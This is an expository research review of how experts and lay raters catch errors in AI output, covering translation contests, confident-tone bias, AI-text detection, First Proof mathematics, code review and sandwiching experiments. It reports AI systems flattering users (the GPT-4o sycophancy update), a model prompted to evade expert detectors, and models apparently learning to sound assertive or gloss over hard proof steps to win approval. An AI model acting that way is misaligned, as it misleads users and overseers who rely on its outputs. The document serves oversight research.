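An early comparison comes from machine translation. WMT, an annual contest between translation systems, had to save money on human evaluation, so it used crowdworkers for some languages and a mix of researchers and translators for others. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators judge again ten sets of English-to-German translations and ten sets of Chinese-to-English translations from the 2020 contest. Human translators had produced some of the sets, but the raters did not know which.

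Crowdworkers and professionals scored the same sentences on the same 0-to-6 scale, and both groups could see the rest of the document. A separate group of six professionals for each language pair then marked the errors in every sentence. The penalty for a major error was usually five points, and the penalty for a minor one was one point. Freitag and colleagues treated these error scores as the truth.

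| Rank of a human translation | Original contest | Crowd, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, second translator | 9th of 9 | 7th of 10 | 2nd of 10 | 2nd of 10 |
| English to German, heavily reworded | 10th of 10 | 5th of 10 | 3rd of 10 | 3rd of 10 |

Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation, but the crowdworkers did not. Linguists had produced the reworded German version by paraphrasing an existing translation as much as they could. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers gave it lower ratings because they prefer literal translations, which are easier to check.

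The crowd was also lenient, and for German it was most lenient about the worst translation, which had the most errors to find. Its average score fell from 5.31 for the best translation to 4.85 for the worst, while the professionals' average fell from 5.16 to 3.32, four times as far. A crowd that was simply generous would have scored every translation higher by a similar amount.

The professionals' verdicts were the standard here, but two separate groups ranked the systems almost identically, so the result doesn't depend on the quirks of one group. They agreed much less about single sentences, with a rank correlation of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement. Part of that disagreement comes from the different scoring methods. Still, professionals who reliably rank whole systems can give noisy ratings of individual outputs, which are what raters judge in RLHF.

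### Errors behind a confident tone

Translation errors are hard to see without knowing both languages. Anyone who checks can find other errors, but the wording discourages checking. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had five language models, now mainly of historical interest, write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. In some runs they gave the model a hidden instruction to sound authoritative, and in others to sound cautious and unsure.

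Crowdworkers then looked for errors, with instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 outputs themselves. These are the shares of outputs in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals to answer:

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

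The crowd found errors about a third as often in the authoritative text as in the cautious text, while the researchers found them twice as often. The researchers checked only about 60 outputs per instruction, so the difference between their error rates for cautious text (12.5%) and authoritative text (24.6%) could be chance. The gap between the crowd's rate for authoritative text (2.2%) and the researchers' (24.6%) is too wide to be chance. The cautious answers may have contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

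Hosking and colleagues rightly put "expert" in quotation marks when they describe their own ratings. They were language-technology researchers with no special knowledge of subjects such as making sloe gin, which one request asked about. Their advantage over the crowdworkers was that they checked more carefully. They also knew what the study was testing, and they concede that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. The experiment shows that careful checkers find errors that crowdworkers miss when an answer sounds confident, but it leaves open whether the same tone would sway a specialist.

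A model can easily learn to sound confident, so training can easily exploit this kind of mistake. The crowd's quality ratings rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). Llama 2, the only model in the study trained with full RLHF, sounded more assertive than the others at the same rated quality. The researchers call this finding preliminary because the models differed in many other ways. Two of the three researchers also worked at Cohere, whose model was the least assertive by this measure.

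### Recognising what a machine wrote

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) collected 150 short non-fiction articles from American publications and had chatbots write another 150 with the same titles. Raters had to say whether a person or a chatbot had written each one. The researchers knew the answers, so they could score the raters without relying on anyone's judgment.

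Four people who rarely or never used language models for writing judged the first 60 articles. They recognised 57% of the machine-written articles but also attributed 52% of the human ones to a machine, so they were close to guessing. Yet they rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5. Five people who often used language models for writing and editing recognised 93% of the machine-written articles and mistook about 3% of the human ones for machine-written. Over all 300 articles, the majority vote of these five was wrong about one.

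The five raters had no training for the task and no feedback on their answers. The researchers found one excellent rater in a first group of five, then recruited four more people with a similar background. All four also did well, which suggests that the background mattered and not just individual talent. Their expertise was familiarity with how models write, such as overused words, lists of exactly three things, and quotations that all sound like the same person. A professor of literature who had never used a chatbot might lack that familiarity.

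Russell and colleagues then tried to use the experts' knowledge to fool them. They paid each expert $45 for a list of the clues that expert used, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and gave it to OpenAI's o1-pro with instructions to write articles that would get past a reader who followed the guidebook. The experts' majority vote was still right on all 60 articles in that batch, though the experts were less confident.

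One of the five, however, recognised none of the 30 disguised articles. This expert had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and had already recognised only 17% of o1-pro's articles without the disguise. The majority vote still worked because the other four relied on different clues and recognised between 87% and 100% of the disguised articles. If the disguise had completely fooled a second expert, the vote would have been right only when all three remaining experts were. Assuming they made their mistakes independently, the vote would then have been right for only about 73% to 84% of the articles, depending on which expert was fooled.

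The experiment gives more evidence about how experts differ from one another than about errors in what they read. Russell and colleagues did not study factual accuracy, and a reader who knows that a machine wrote an article can still believe a false claim in it. The attempt to disguise the machine's writing also used a single set of written instructions, whereas in RLHF a model would adjust thousands of times to whatever the readers failed to catch.

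### When lay raters do as well

Experts have a smaller advantage when the evidence is public and the main job is to find it. For the doctoral thesis *In Crowd Veritas*, Soprano (2023) gathered thousands of crowdworkers' judgments on the truth of statements from collections by professional fact-checkers such as PolitiFact. The crowd's judgments often agreed with the experts'. The quality of the crowd's judgments depended on timing and on the workers' experience, and it improved over time in longer studies.

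The professionals' verdicts again served as the ground truth, so the thesis cannot show where the crowd was right and the fact-checkers were wrong. But the result suggests that part of a fact-checker's expertise is knowing how to look for evidence, which a lay person can learn by doing the task repeatedly.

Evidence that anyone can check helps only if raters use it. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, had 124 crowdworkers mark errors in short promotional summaries of hotels. The workers needed no special knowledge, because the hotel's description was on the screen and the instructions encouraged them to search it. Yet only 24% passed two attention checks, even though passing earned them a bonus. One of the checks was a summary in which a hotel in Dubai had a view of the Hudson River.

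When experts from the hotel-search company trivago re-examined 60 of the passages the crowd had marked as errors, 32 contained no error. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked a fact as unsupported when they couldn't quickly find it in a long description. These raters rejected correct statements, whereas the crowdworkers who trusted an authoritative tone accepted false ones. Training on such rejections would penalise true details that are hard to find. Attentive lay raters could probably have avoided most of these mistakes.

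Experts' tastes can also shift. Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) found that trained writers' dislike of AI prose changed after the model was fine-tuned (trained further) on authors' work. This change in preference doesn't show that the writers were deceived, because a writer can enjoy a machine's imitation of a novelist without accepting anything false. But it matters to developers who count on experts to reject machine text because it reads badly. Further training can remove the bad style, and experts would then have to catch any factual errors without relying on style.

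### Able to see an error, but not looking for it

Experts catch an error only if they check the part of the answer that contains it. In a 2026 study, scientists missed mistakes that any of them could have recognised.

For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) recruited ten scientists and engineers with 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each chose three papers they had written and asked an AI system twelve questions about them. They first commented freely as they read the answers, then reviewed them again using a list of questions about specific kinds of error. The study had no lay raters for comparison, and the scientists' own knowledge of their papers was the standard for correctness.

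Without help, all ten scientists noticed places where the system had misunderstood a paper. One asked what a diffractive optic is and received a fluent answer that listed reflection, refraction and absorption alongside diffraction. The scientist objected that these are different processes and that a diffractive optic works by diffraction. A lay reader would have had little reason to doubt the answer.

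But only one of the ten scientists deliberately checked the citations, in which the system often invented details such as journal names, page numbers and authors. Another noticed a false citation by chance, because the error was in their own name. When using the list, eight of the ten found false citation details according to the study's table, though its text mentions only five. The second reading may also have helped, since everyone had already read the answers once before using the list.

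Anyone can check a citation in a library catalogue without scientific knowledge, but they need a reason to do so. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the scientists didn't know that language models often invent citations, and that checking them is tedious in a time-limited session.

The earlier model of a rater's false positive rate, where *k* is the share of wrong answers whose fault she would recognise, assumes that she would eventually look everywhere. If she examines the faulty part in only a share *h* of wrong answers, the lowest rate she can reach is

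*f = 1 − hk*

Suppose a scientist would recognise 95% of false citations but checks the citations in only one answer out of ten, so she misses about 90% of the false ones. A lay rater who would recognise only 80% but checks every answer will miss 20%. The lay rater is the better evaluator for this kind of error, although she could not judge the technical content of an answer about diffractive optics.

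*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured how well people notice errors when told to look for them. Twelve experts, each with at least a first degree and some teaching experience, scored twelve teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, and rated their agreement with each from 1 to 5. In the instructions, the researchers warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but did not tell them that they had replaced some of its scores with false ones, at least two points away from the original on a five-point scale.

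The experts could tell planted errors from correct scores to some extent, with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.77. This is the chance that a randomly chosen planted error received less agreement than a randomly chosen correct score, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If agreement of 1 or 2 counts as an objection, the experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. They caught larger errors more often, 55% of those four points off compared with 29% of those two points off.

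A lack of subject knowledge can't explain most of these misses, because Dong and colleagues kept only planted errors that a viewer could verify from the video itself. The experts had also scored every video before seeing the AI's verdict, so in many cases they had probably already given a score that contradicted it.

After seeing the AI's scores, the experts changed 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. The researchers take this as a sign that people often recognise a problem without acting on it. But an expert who keeps her rating after seeing a false score from the AI has usually done the right thing. The unchanged ratings are therefore reassuring, since the planted scores can have pulled at most about a fifth of the ratings towards them. It is less reassuring that the experts let more than half of the planted errors pass without objecting. A developer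 who collected only their agreement with the AI would have recorded neutral or favourable verdicts on those errors.

The study also contains an error that took subject knowledge to catch. One biology video placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but it happens before meiosis begins. All twelve experts accepted the explanation when they first rated the video, though one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it. The AI judge found the mistake. The experts had teaching experience but lacked the biology they needed, so telling them to look harder would not have helped.

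The two kinds of failure call for different remedies, although both would affect a reward model trained on the verdicts in the same way. A checklist can help a rater who doesn't look for errors. Hosking and colleagues found that raters who first went through a list of possible errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely. But the scientists found their list of 34 questions tiring. A checklist, like a rubric, also can't include a mistake that nobody has seen yet, and false citations were on the scientists' list only because the researchers had already met them in an earlier phase.

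When errors are rare, even an expert who is willing to check may stop raising objections because she keeps finding that they were unfounded. At the rates in the teaching-video study, if one AI score in twenty were wrong, about four out of five objections would be mistaken.

### Which outputs came from training on approval

These comparisons bear on the dispute only as far as the outputs resemble those of a model trained to win approval. Most don't:

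| Study | Who or what produced the material | Training on human approval | What counted as truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitag and colleagues | Translators and translation systems of 2020 | None reported | Professionals' error marks |
| Hosking and colleagues | Five language models | RLHF for Llama 2; tuning on preference scores for Cohere's models | The researchers' own checks |
| Russell and colleagues | Journalists and commercial chatbots | Part of how such chatbots are made, but not with these readers | Known authorship |
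| Soprano | People making public statements | None | Fact-checkers' verdicts |
| Schmidtová and colleagues | A language model | Unclear | In-house experts' checks |
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | Mixtral, an open language model | Unclear | The scientists' knowledge of their own papers |
| Dong and colleagues | Researchers, who planted false scores | None for the planted errors | The planted errors themselves |

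None of the studies compared the same model before and after RLHF, so they can't show whether training raised the experts' false positive rate less than the lay raters'. They do partly support skeptics who doubt that a model trained to please lay people would mislead experts. The translators and the scientists saw faults that less knowledgeable readers would probably have accepted. A model that a crowd rewarded for literal translations would not automatically impress a professional.

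Replacing lay raters with scientists, however, would not have solved the problem of false citations. Lay raters who never check references don't reward a model for getting them right, and most of the scientists would have accepted the same references. A citation check would have solved the problem, and a lay assistant or a program could do it.

None of the studies directly tests whether experts would be misled by a model trained to please them, because none trained a model on the verdicts of the experts who judged it. The closest evidence comes from the disguised articles, where one expert's success rate fell to zero while the panel's held up. If the model had been rewarded according to the scientists' unprompted verdicts, it would have lost approval for misreading a paper but usually not for inventing a page number. Training could then have made it better at the science while leaving its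 references as unreliable as before.

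## How experts have fared with real AI work

In several recent cases, specialists judged substantial work by a capable model, such as a research proposal or a mathematical proof, and somebody later checked it more strictly. The later check can expose the specialists' mistakes, which a study cannot do if it treats expert verdicts as the truth. But checkers find only the kinds of error they look for, and people mostly recheck work when something prompts them to, so nobody can estimate from these cases how often experts are wrong.

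### Research ideas before and after the work

A research proposal is hard to grade because nobody yet knows whether the idea works. In one study, 79 expert reviewers scored proposals for research on language models without knowing who wrote them. Some proposals came from other researchers and some from an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the reviewers gave the AI's ideas higher average scores. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, later tested the ideas by having people carry them out.

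For the new study, 43 experienced researchers each received one of these ideas, chosen at random within a topic they knew. They spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper on the results. A group of 58 reviewers, drawn from a similar population to the first, then judged the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from, spending about 52 minutes on each review.

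| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell further than those for the human ideas on all four measures, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The human ideas finished ahead, but with only 43 ideas, that lead could be due to chance.

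Overall scores fell for both the human and the AI ideas once reviewers had results to criticise. The human ideas lost 0.63 points. If reviewers were equally harsh on the AI's ideas, that would explain about a third of their 1.98-point fall. Harshness probably explains less of the change in effectiveness scores, because the first reviewers had, on average, predicted almost exactly how well the human ideas would work but overestimated the AI's ideas by nearly two points. Random forecasting errors would have averaged out in both groups.

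The reviewers' comments suggest some reasons. When they judged proposals, they often assumed that the experiments would succeed, and one admitted that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". Some of the AI's proposals were also too ambitious for a three-month project. One called for native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, which a reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. Six of the 24 AI ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way, compared with none of the 19 human ideas. But when Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

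The second group of reviewers had much the same expertise as the first but better evidence. They noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods, unsuitable measures and high computing requirements. Some of these faults concerned the design of the experiments, so a reader of the proposal might have caught them earlier.

The reviewers scored the agent's finished proposals, and their scores were not used to train it. Such scores would make a poor training reward, because on most measures an idea's score before the experiments was only weakly related to its score afterwards. Among the AI's ideas, those that excited reviewers most at first tended to excite them less once the results were in. Si and colleagues suggest training reward models on the outcomes of completed research instead.

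A reviewer could in principle find plagiarism by reading the proposal itself. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi asked experts to look for plagiarism in AI-written research proposals, and the experts found significant levels of it. The paper's case studies include copied work that had already passed several layers of filtering and expert review. Automated plagiarism detectors were also inadequate. A program that compares wording can easily miss a borrowed method that a model has described in new words.

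The reviewers who passed the copied work may have known enough to recognise it if they had searched for earlier papers with the same method. Similarly, the scientists overlooked invented citations because they weren't checking for them. Reviewers who did find copying probably found it because they were told to look, although that instruction may also lead reviewers to see plagiarism in an ordinary resemblance between two papers. Unrecognised borrowing could also have inflated the novelty scores in the earlier study, since Gupta and Pruthi credit Si with releasing the code for generating proposals. Neither study reports that anyone trained that system to hide its sources from reviewers.

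### Proofs that experts accepted

Mathematics ought to suit expert evaluators, because a proof contains all the evidence they need. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) set AI systems ten questions from the research of eleven mathematicians. The mathematicians had already solved them, with proofs of about five pages or less, but had not published the answers. They posted the questions on 5 February 2026, invited anyone to try them, and posted their solutions on 13 February.

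The organisers did not grade the entries, so there is no official list of right and wrong answers. The companies' own accounts show which claims changed.

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems as soon as the deadline passed. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that six had a high chance of being correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) listed only five (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10). OpenAI had at first thought its proof of problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. It does not say who had checked that proof or for how long. So a company with expert advisers accepted a wrong proof, but a specialist in that field may not have.

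The organisers' commentary discusses a different attempt at problem 2, by the public model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, but it shows how such a proof can mislead. The question asks whether a single function works for every member of a large family. In its best attempt, the model chose a suitable function and correctly reduced the question to showing that a certain integral is not zero, which is the central part of the problem. It then relied on a supposedly standard result to supply a second function that would make this step easy, but such a function can never have the properties the model claimed. Paul Nelson, who set the problem, could see from the simplest case that the strategy would fail. He then looked for the first place where the proof claimed more than is generally true.

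Mohammed Abouzaid worked in a similar way on problem 8, which is about whether one can always smooth a certain kind of surface made of flat faces. The two best attempts by public models smoothed the surface near each corner and then tried to join the pieces. Abouzaid knew there had to be a gap, because neither proof covered whether the choices made at the corners and along the edges were compatible, but he found the error in one of them only "after a careful reading". That proof assumed that one can choose regions around the edges that do not overlap the regions around the corners. A reader without his idea of what the proof needed might well have missed that assumption.

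Experts disagreed about Google's answer to the same problem. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that two versions of Google DeepMind's mathematics agent answered six of the ten problems. At least two academic mathematicians assessed each of the six. Before the deadline, three outside specialists in symplectic geometry judged one version's proof of problem 8 correct. A mathematician inside Google had doubts, so the team asked for more opinions. In the end, five of seven experts accepted the proof, and two considered it incomplete.

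According to Feng and colleagues, the experts essentially agreed about the mathematics. None of them reported an error, and most found parts of the proof vague, especially where it extended the smoothing from the corners along the edges. They disagreed about whether a proof this sketchy was publishable after minor revisions, which was Google's standard for "correct". *RMA* (2026), a paper on another mathematics agent, uses a stricter rule. At least three experts judge each First Proof solution, and it counts as correct only if all of them agree. Under that rule, a five-to-two split would be inconclusive.

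Of the claims that can be traced, experts or their employers clearly reversed one, OpenAI's problem 2. Google's problem 8 went from unanimous acceptance to a divided verdict. The many public entries may include other such cases. Scientific American reported that experts soon questioned several solutions that had at first looked credible.

Experts also caught a bad proof that an AI check had let through. One version of Google's agent submitted a proof of problem 7 after an automated reviewer had called an earlier draft fixable and revised it. The mathematicians found a critical flaw in the proof, which used a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes the shape of a space, without the assumptions the rule needs. The organisers had warned of the same mistake in their comments.

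Neither company reports training its system on mathematicians' verdicts about proofs, but experts influenced which proofs the public saw. OpenAI says that for some problems people chose the best of several attempts to present, and that it sometimes asked the model to expand a proof after expert feedback. Google's team chose one solution for each problem from those its two agents produced.

Choosing among attempts is a weak form of optimization against the people who choose. Suppose an expert accepts 10% of wrong proofs, and a model makes five wrong attempts. If her mistakes are independent, the chance that she accepts at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. OpenAI does not say whether it selected its proof of problem 2 this way, so selection is only a possible explanation for that mistake.

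The organisers controlled a second round much more closely. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems in May and June 2026. Two or three referees assessed each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written it. The 30 referees met for two days, so they had roughly half to three-quarters of a day per report if they did all the work there.

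Between them, the four systems solved seven of the ten problems, counting solutions that needed only minor corrections. The referees repeatedly found that the proofs covered routine parts in great detail and glossed over the hardest steps. Some proofs cited "standard arguments" for a key claim, and others cited papers that did not contain the result they needed. Several solutions to one problem followed an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, even using his labels, but did not cite that paper.

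These referees had more time than most raters, worked in their own field and knew that a machine had written the proofs. They caught many faults. Nobody has yet reported a stricter check of the proofs they passed, so it is unknown whether they missed other faults.

The organisers also had to decide what a passing grade meant, which Google's experts had disagreed about. They told referees to count a gap in a proof as minor only if they would trust a knowledgeable mathematician to repair it and would not need to check the repair themselves.

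### Code that had already passed

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained AI "critics" at OpenAI to point out problems in code written by language models. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked "flawless", even though most of those tasks did not involve code. In separate comparisons, the critics caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI had paid to review code.

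This evidence is closer to RLHF than the research proposals are. A rater who calls a faulty answer flawless makes the kind of mistake that training can reinforce. But a count of hundreds of errors does not give a false positive rate, and the raters of ChatGPT's data were not all specialists in what they judged. The result also concerns mistakes in the data before a model learned from them, so it does not show that later models made more such mistakes because raters had approved them. AI critics can also report bugs that don't exist, so they are a fallible check, and using them raises the separate question of how well people work with AI assistance.

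In more recent work on code, experts were stricter than automated tests. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, asked software maintainers, who decide which changes become part of a project, to review AI-written code that had passed such tests. The tests came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark in which AI agents try to fix real problems in existing software.

METR reports in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code that passed the benchmark. This figure is corrected for noise in the maintainers' decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025, so newer systems may do better. METR also notes that the agents, unlike human programmers, had no chance to respond to feedback.

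Maintainers sometimes reject code that gives correct results because they also care whether they will be able to read and change it later, so a developer can't infer from passing tests alone that an expert would accept the code. The programming half of the 2024 experiment used a full set of tests as the ground truth, which is reasonable for contest problems with one right output per input. For ordinary software, the same standard would accept many changes that an expert rejects. Paying experts to review those changes would therefore add information, even though test results aren't affected by carelessness.

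### Faults that experts caught or half noticed

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and each produced a paper. The researchers then graded the agents' papers. Having spent months on the questions, they were likely among the people best placed to judge the answers.

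The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors unambiguously rejected both papers because the agents had made no substantial progress on the research questions. A second model with different supporting software failed in similar ways. Kirgis and colleagues chose this method partly because they distrust ordinary peer review, where overloaded reviewers judge AI-written papers inconsistently.

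Two papers are a small sample, researchers might be hard on a rival attempt at their own question, and no independent panel rechecked their verdicts. Still, experts who already knew what a good answer required were not persuaded by finished code and a complete paper. Few developers could hire such evaluators for everyday training, since nobody has already spent months on most questions. The study also did not use the researchers' verdicts to train the agents, so it tests experts only as outside judges.

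A case at OpenAI shows that expert doubts help only if somebody acts on them. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI described its mistakes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separated the changes' effects.

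Before the release, automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users generally looked good. OpenAI also has experienced model designers talk at length with each new model, and some said this one "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy then. It released the update because the trial users liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

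The expert testers' judgments were somewhat better than the users' ratings, since the testers noticed a symptom, though they didn't identify the fault. OpenAI made the larger mistake by giving the ratings more weight. If the company had delayed the release because of the testers' doubts, it might have found the problem before the public did. It has since promised to block releases over such doubts even when user trials look good.

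The testers' warning may look clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. OpenAI does not say how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless. If they object to half of all updates, an objection is weak evidence about any particular one. A developer would need a record of past warnings to know how much to trust a new one.

### How far training explains the misses

Not all of these cases involve training on human approval, and the people who made the first judgment were not always experts:

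| Case | First judgment | Later check | Link to training on approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Reviewers preferred the AI's ideas | Reviewers marked them down after the experiments | None with these reviewers |
| *All That Glitters is Not Novel* | Some copied proposals passed expert review | Experts looking for plagiarism found it | None reported |
| OpenAI, problem 2 | The company thought the proof likely correct | Mathematicians' commentary changed its view | None reported, though people chose among some attempts |
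| Feng and colleagues, problem 8 | Three of three specialists accepted the proof | Five of seven experts accepted it | None reported, though people chose a preferred solution |
| McAleese and colleagues | Raters marked answers "flawless" | AI critics found errors | The answers were training data |
| *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* | Automated tests passed the code | Maintainers would reject about half | None reported |
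| OpenAI, GPT-4o update | Users liked the model, and some testers had doubts | Sycophancy became clear after release | User ratings were part of the reward |

Specialists can accept wrong work even when the model wasn't trained to persuade them. The pathologists who estimated tumour cells sometimes abandoned a correct judgment after seeing an AI's wrong figure, which came with no argument. So when someone misses an error in a model's work, that is weak evidence that training taught the model to get errors past people.

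None of these cases has the same experts judge a model before and after it was trained on their approval, which would be better evidence. The GPT-4o update has the clearest link between approval and a fault, but the approval came from ordinary users, and the experts had doubts. The faulty answers in ChatGPT's training data show how raters' mistakes could enter the reward, but not what the model learned from them.

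People with relevant knowledge found most of the faults once they had better evidence, a specific instruction or a reason to look again. This supports paying for careful expert judgment, but the support is weaker than it looks because the record would not include an error that every expert missed.

Some of the proofs write out the easy steps in full and only assert the hard ones. Training on approval could explain this, since a model rewarded for proofs that look complete would learn to write them this way. But a model that cannot do the hard step and has been told to produce a proof might write the same thing. In the February tests, the organisers had asked for a "rigorous and complete answer". On problem 6, Google's Gemini presented its answer as a proof but ended it with a very vague explanation, while ChatGPT 5.2 Pro wrote that it could not answer the question and gave a weaker result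 that was correct. Deciding between training on approval and inability as the cause would require knowing whether the developers had rewarded proofs that mathematicians accepted, and how the models handled the hard steps before that training.

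## Sandwiching experiments

In most cases where specialists judged AI work, lay people did not judge the same work, so those cases cannot show how much the specialists' knowledge helped. Sandwiching experiments involve both groups. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than lay people but worse than experts. Lay people then supervise the model, and the researchers use expert judgment to score how well the lay people did.

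Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021 as practice for supervising AI systems that know more than any expert. People may one day have to do this with nobody to tell them whether they have succeeded. The lay people in a sandwiching experiment are in a similar position, except that experts can check their work afterwards.

### A model between two groups of people

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into a procedure in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using one of Cotra's examples. Suppose people without medical training want a model to give reliable medical advice. They can question the model, compare its answers or retrain it, but they are not allowed to ask a doctor or read the medical literature. Once they are convinced the advice is good, doctors check it and compare it with the advice the model gives when doctors carefully supervise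 it. If the lay people were wrong, the researchers try another method of supervision. The aim is to find a method that works the first time, without the doctors.

The same design can measure how much of raters' error comes from missing expertise. For this, lay people and experts have to judge the same outputs with the same tools and the same amount of time. Here are some invented false positive rates:

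| | Three minutes | No time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lay raters | 50% | 40% |
| Experts | 30% | 10% |

In this example, knowledge lowers the rate by 20 points when raters are in a hurry and by 30 points when they are not. If a supervision method lowered the rate for unhurried lay raters from 40% to 25%, it would close half the gap between them and the experts.

Experiments so far have been simpler than this. Bowman and colleagues let participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and used an existing answer key in place of the experts.

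### Talking to an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues gave participants two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. One set came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions ranging from high school to professional level, many of which require specialised knowledge. The other came from QuALITY, and participants had five minutes to answer a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. Only the MMLU questions tested missing expertise, because any good reader could have answered the QuALITY questions with more time.

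The researchers hired ten people through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, and assigned five to each task. Each person answered 100 questions with a chat assistant, then another 100 without it. They saw the right answer after each question, feedback that people supervising a more knowledgeable system would not have. The assistant was an Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters, far less capable than current systems.

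The researchers excluded one person from each group who did better alone (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) than the model, because the design requires lay people who do worse. This left only four people per task and made it harder to see cases where the assistant didn't help.

| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
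| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people with model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Giving people the assistant closed 55% of the gap between their unaided score and the expert score on MMLU, and 63% on QuALITY. But a developer could also use the model's answers without involving a person. Starting from the model's own best score, adding a person closed about 40% of the remaining gap on MMLU and 37% on QuALITY. The MMLU percentages are rough because the expert score is a guess at how a committee of specialists would do.

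Talking to the assistant also made people more confident. Their average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. These averages are close to their actual accuracy, but most of the errors in the combined vote came with maximum confidence, about 16 of 22 on MMLU and about 11 of 14 on QuALITY. On MMLU, the vote reached maximum confidence on 84 of the 100 questions and was right on 81% of those.

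The voting rule accounts for some of this. It multiplies the four people's probabilities, so if each is 60% sure of the same answer, the group's combined confidence is about 99%. This calculation assumes that the four formed their opinions independently, but they had all consulted the same model. A single false claim from the model could mislead all four, and their agreement would still count as strong evidence under the rule.

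Participants found ways to guard against the assistant's mistakes. Some asked for definitions and background facts before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer would not influence them. Others asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question in a new conversation, to see whether the assistant contradicted itself. Bowman and colleagues still saw participants accept false claims that sounded confident and plausible, because they knew too little to challenge them.

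### Whose knowledge produced the gain

Recchia and colleagues, who also ran the experiment with about 20 minutes of online research per question, re-analysed the data from this study and a replication of it. On MMLU, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. They sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In the replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If clever questioning had produced the gain, we might expect longer conversations to have led to more correct answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may simply have given their own answer when they knew it and trusted the model when they didn't.

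The correlation does not prove this, because people probably sent more messages about hard questions. Longer conversations would then coincide with more errors even if every extra message helped.

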